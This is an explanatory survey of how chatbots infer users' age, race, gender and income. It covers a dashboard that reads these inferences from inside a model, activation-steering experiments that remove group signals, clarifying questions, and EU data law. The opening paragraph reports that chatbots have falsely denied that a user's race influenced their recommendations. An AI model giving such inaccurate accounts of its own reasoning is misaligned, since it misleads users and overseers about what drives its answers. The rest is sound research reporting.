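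### Showing users what the system infers

Tone sliders don't remove a chatbot's hidden inferences about the user's age or income. Asking the chatbot about these inferences doesn't reliably reveal them, since chatbots have often falsely denied that a user's race influenced their recommendations. A Harvard laboratory led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg therefore built a dashboard that reads the inferences from inside the model.

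Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the idea to a question Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese about what to wear to a formal work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to addressing her as a woman.

The dashboard, a 2024 prototype called TalkTuner, runs on one of Meta's Llama models. Beside the chat it displays the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status, and how confident each estimate is. To obtain an estimate, the program adds an unfinished sentence about the user and records the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, h. A simple classifier then scores each group g:

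score(g) = w_g · h + b_g.

The weights w_g and the constant b_g come from training on conversations labelled with the user's group. The dashboard shows the group with the highest score as the most likely. Users can override an estimate by selecting a different group. The program then pushes the internal activity towards that group, and the answers change accordingly.

Nineteen students tried an interface that let them see and adjust the chatbot's model of them. Seven said that it made the chatbot more transparent. Some felt validated by seeing the model, while others felt watched. One said that if the user model was always there, it was better to see and adjust it than to leave it invisible. These reactions show that people value the information, but they don't show that correcting an estimate led to better answers.

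It's also uncertain what the dashboard measures. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) point out that the training conversations were written by a language model told to reflect particular kinds of user, so it marked the groups mostly through stereotypes. A classifier trained on these conversations may partly detect stereotyped topics. In Weaver's example, a user who mentions a transistor radio is classified as an "older adult". Participants in a workshop on the prototype also worried that some of these classifiers reflect stereotypes more than insight.

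Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their own classifiers on plain self-introductions instead. They found that stated facts can become harder to detect as a conversation continues. When users gave their age and then talked about neutral subjects for six rounds, the classifier for OLMo 2 recovered the right age group only 67% of the time, compared with over 90% for Llama 3.1. Shifting the model's internal activity towards the user's stated identity counteracted the stereotypes. A single correction typed into the chat may therefore be less reliable than one the program reapplies at every turn.

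People react in more mixed ways when shown more detailed guesses about themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a program that drew conclusions about 18 ChatGPT users from their chat histories, such as that a user might be socially isolated. Each participant rated about twelve conclusions, half chosen by the participant and half chosen by the program for being especially sensitive. A model could draw these conclusions, but ChatGPT had not necessarily done so.

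On average, the 18 participants were comfortable (4.0 out of 5) and more curious than upset, though 14 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They rated 77% of the 215 conclusions accurate. Of the conclusions that made people uncomfortable, 22 were wrong and 15 were right. In one of the wrong ones, a detail from a job advertisement that the user had pasted into the chat was mistaken for a fact about the user. One of the right ones concerned legal records related to a participant's gender identity.

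A button for correcting mistakes would help with the 22 but not the 15. For accurate conclusions, people wanted to restrict who could use them and for what. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's own provider using them (3.75 out of 5), but much less so with advertisers (2.58) or with other companies' software that would act on them (2.34). The 18 participants had agreed to upload their chat histories, so they may be more relaxed about this than most users.

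Users of ChatGPT can already read and delete its stored memories, but they rarely decide what goes in. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that only 84 of 2,050 memory entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a share of 4.64% in a larger sample of 7,051 updates. The smaller study searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so it would miss a hint like "I'm vegetarian, by the way". Even so, most users would have to check their stored memories regularly to know what they contained.

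### Ignoring group cues, or removing their signal

An operator can instead try to stop the model from using the user's group at all. The simplest way is to leave out the group label. This reduced stereotyped choices in the speech models that Ambilduke and colleagues tested, but made them much worse at tailoring answers on request.

Omitting labels also doesn't remove cues from the conversation itself. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of such cues inside five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They started with 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine groups, all written by GPT-4o. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game. The other version had neutral details in the same places. The users never stated their group, and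 both versions ended with a request for five films.

The researchers measured the change in the films in two ways, by comparing plot summaries and by counting films associated with the group. They then recorded the model's internal activity, A, at the end of the request, when the model has processed the whole conversation, and took the difference:

ΔA = A(conversation with cues) − A(neutral conversation).

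A model processes text in a series of layers, and only some of them matter for a given effect. Yan and colleagues found these layers with activation patching, in which they copied activity from one run of a model into another and checked whether the output changed. In the layers that mattered, they divided the length of ΔA by the length of the activity for the request alone. They then compared the resulting number for each pair of conversations with how much the films had changed.

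The largest of the 80 correlations was 0.87, for cues that the user was Asian in Llama 3 8B. For cues that the user was Black, the correlation between the signal and the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. The signal predicted little where cues barely changed the films.

The signal may still not represent race or age. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa has introduced a topic as well as a hint about their race, and a model could recommend related films without inferring anything about the person. Yan and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish responding to the topic from inferring a trait. The difference matters because responding only to the topic attributes no trait to the user, so it is not stereotyping as defined earlier.

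To remove a signal, they averaged ΔA over many conversations to get a direction v of length 1, and changed the internal activity h to

h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

With α = 1, this deletes the part of h that lies along v. They tried values up to 5. At α = 5, that part is reversed and four times as large as it was.

Removal was tested on three of the models. In conversations with cues to both race and age, removing the race signal from Qwen3-8B at strength α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with the user's race by 0.128, or about two-thirds of a film in a list of five. Altering the activity in a random direction changed the share by 0.001. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5 and 0.6 at α = 1.

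Telling the model to ignore demographics generally worked less well than removal. Measured by the films' plots, removal had up to 9.2 times the effect of the instruction on Qwen3-8B, and on Mistral 7B the instruction sometimes moved the films *towards* the cue. The 9.2 figure overstates removal's advantage, because the plot measure counts any drift away from the films that a cue produces, and removal also caused drift from the films linked to the attribute that the researchers were trying to leave alone.

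Counting the films associated with each group gives a stricter test. Yan and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model, pair of attributes and target. Removing the target attribute significantly reduced the films linked to it in seven combinations, but films linked to the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those. The best case was Mistral, where removing gender lowered the share of gender-linked films by 0.169 and changed the share of race-linked films by only 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, the shares of race-linked and age-linked films both fell, by 0.130 and 0.104 respectively.

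A likely reason is that the signals overlap. Before removing race, the researchers subtracted from the race direction whatever it shared with the average age direction. But the age signal in any one conversation differs from the average, so it can still overlap with the race direction. Suppose the age signal in one conversation has a length of 1, with a component of 0.3 along the race direction. Removing race at α = 1 deletes this component and leaves an age signal of 0.95, nearly intact. At α = 5 the component becomes −1.2, which is larger in magnitude than the remaining 0.95. A setting strong enough to suppress race can therefore distort how the model uses age.

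Some adaptation to users' traits may be worth keeping. A child who asks for films should get children's films, and Yan and colleagues warn that this protection could be lost if the age signal is removed. They present the method as a way to study models, not as ready for use in products.

### Asking first, or waiting for evidence

A clarifying question replaces the guess with the user's own answer. In the theory section, asking was worthwhile over a wide range of uncertainty if a question annoys the user only slightly. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another drawback, that people check the agent's answer less carefully after it asks them a clarifying question.

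In one study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and then followed those preferences in its answer. For the other half, it chose between the options at random. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated at the start. For example, the assistant chose a lock that would take two weeks to install when the user needed it within one week.

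| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. All the differences in the table are significant except the last. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that people accepted more faulty answers, but acceptance of correct answers rose by about the same amount. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so people did not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Some of the extra acceptance is also reasonable, because the answers fitted people's preferences better.

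More worryingly, people who were asked questions pointed out a fault 23% of the time when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. Being asked about installation seems to have reassured them that the assistant had got installation right. An agent that asks about a user's background could create the same false confidence, although this experiment did not involve traits or stereotypes.

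Developers also have to decide what an agent should ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a training method that starts with a complete user profile and removes one fact at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each missing fact, a model writes the question that would recover it. Training on these questions in reverse order teaches an agent to ask about a favourite genre before a particular artist. Another model simulates the user and answers from the full profile, so the method doesn't account for real people's impatience or their uncertainty about what they like.

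The benchmark *PrefDisco* (2025) includes a mode in which the model has to ask a fixed number of questions before answering. This makes models easy to compare but would irritate users of a product, since simple requests, such as converting miles to kilometres, can be answered without any questions.

After asking its questions, the agent still needs a rule for everything the user didn't mention. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs the model to use only the preferences that came up and "neutral defaults" for the rest. Under this rule, a first name or a dialect would never count as evidence of taste. The rule serves users less well when their group does predict what they want, at least until they state those preferences.

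An agent can also wait and learn from how the user behaves. In the simulated hotel and restaurant bookings, this helped more reliably than adapting to correct personality labels. Zhong and colleagues found that real conversations partly offset the effect of demographic profiles, especially in the models that stereotyped most. They warn that an agent with a long memory could lose this benefit if it condenses its memories into a demographic summary. It is safer for the agent to record what a user did, such as turning down a party one Tuesday, than to label the user a typical introvert.

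### The objection that neutral means majority

Ignoring identity favors one group if the default already suits that group. Chatbots' recommendations without any racial cue closely resembled those they gave White users. The film experiment suggests the same pattern, since cues that a user was Black changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues that a user was White did not significantly change them in any. The White cues may just have been weaker. But if the default list is close to what the models would offer White users, removing the race signal gives everyone that list, which disadvantages only some users.

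Those who think agents should ignore identity can reply that the operator should change the default. Suppose 80 of every 100 users want option A and 20 want option B. An agent that always suggests A fails 20 people, and one that guesses from group membership will fail some people in both groups. An agent that suggests both gives all 100 users the option they want without needing information about anyone's race, though its answer is slightly longer. Under the rule that Ambilduke and colleagues apply, users can still ask the agent to consider their identity.

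This reply is convincing for lists of films or neighbourhoods, which can include several options. It is less convincing for tone, because an agent can use only one tone at a time, and people who are poorly served by the default would have to change the settings more often than others. It is also unclear how much users would lose, because the film experiment used invented conversations and no Black viewer said which list was better.

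### Legal limits in the European Union

European law restricts some kinds of inference whether or not they would help the user. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, prohibits processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly. The case concerned officials' published declarations of interests, which could reveal sexual orientation through a partner's name.

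A stored note that a user is autistic is therefore sensitive data, even if the program inferred it. Extraversion and gender are not on the list, but the ordinary rules still cover them when a company links them to an identifiable person. Those rules give the person the right to see the data and demand corrections. It is much less clear how the regulation applies to a pattern of activity that exists briefly inside a model and that nobody records.

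The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses these sensitive categories. It also requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. The ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were uneasy about advertisers and recommendation systems using conclusions drawn about them, and both rules address that use. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant does not obviously fit that definition.

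Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A voice can supply biometric data, but typed words do not. The ban does not mention age or gender, so it would not cover speech models' guesses about them. The act also bans inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer generally could not use a chatbot that inferred employees' emotions from their pulse and adapted its arguments accordingly.

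A further ban, which applies wherever the agent is used, covers AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover sales advice that took advantage of a user's debts, but almost certainly not a patronising answer to a pensioner. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to both the data protection regulation and the AI Act, so operators should check the current text of each.
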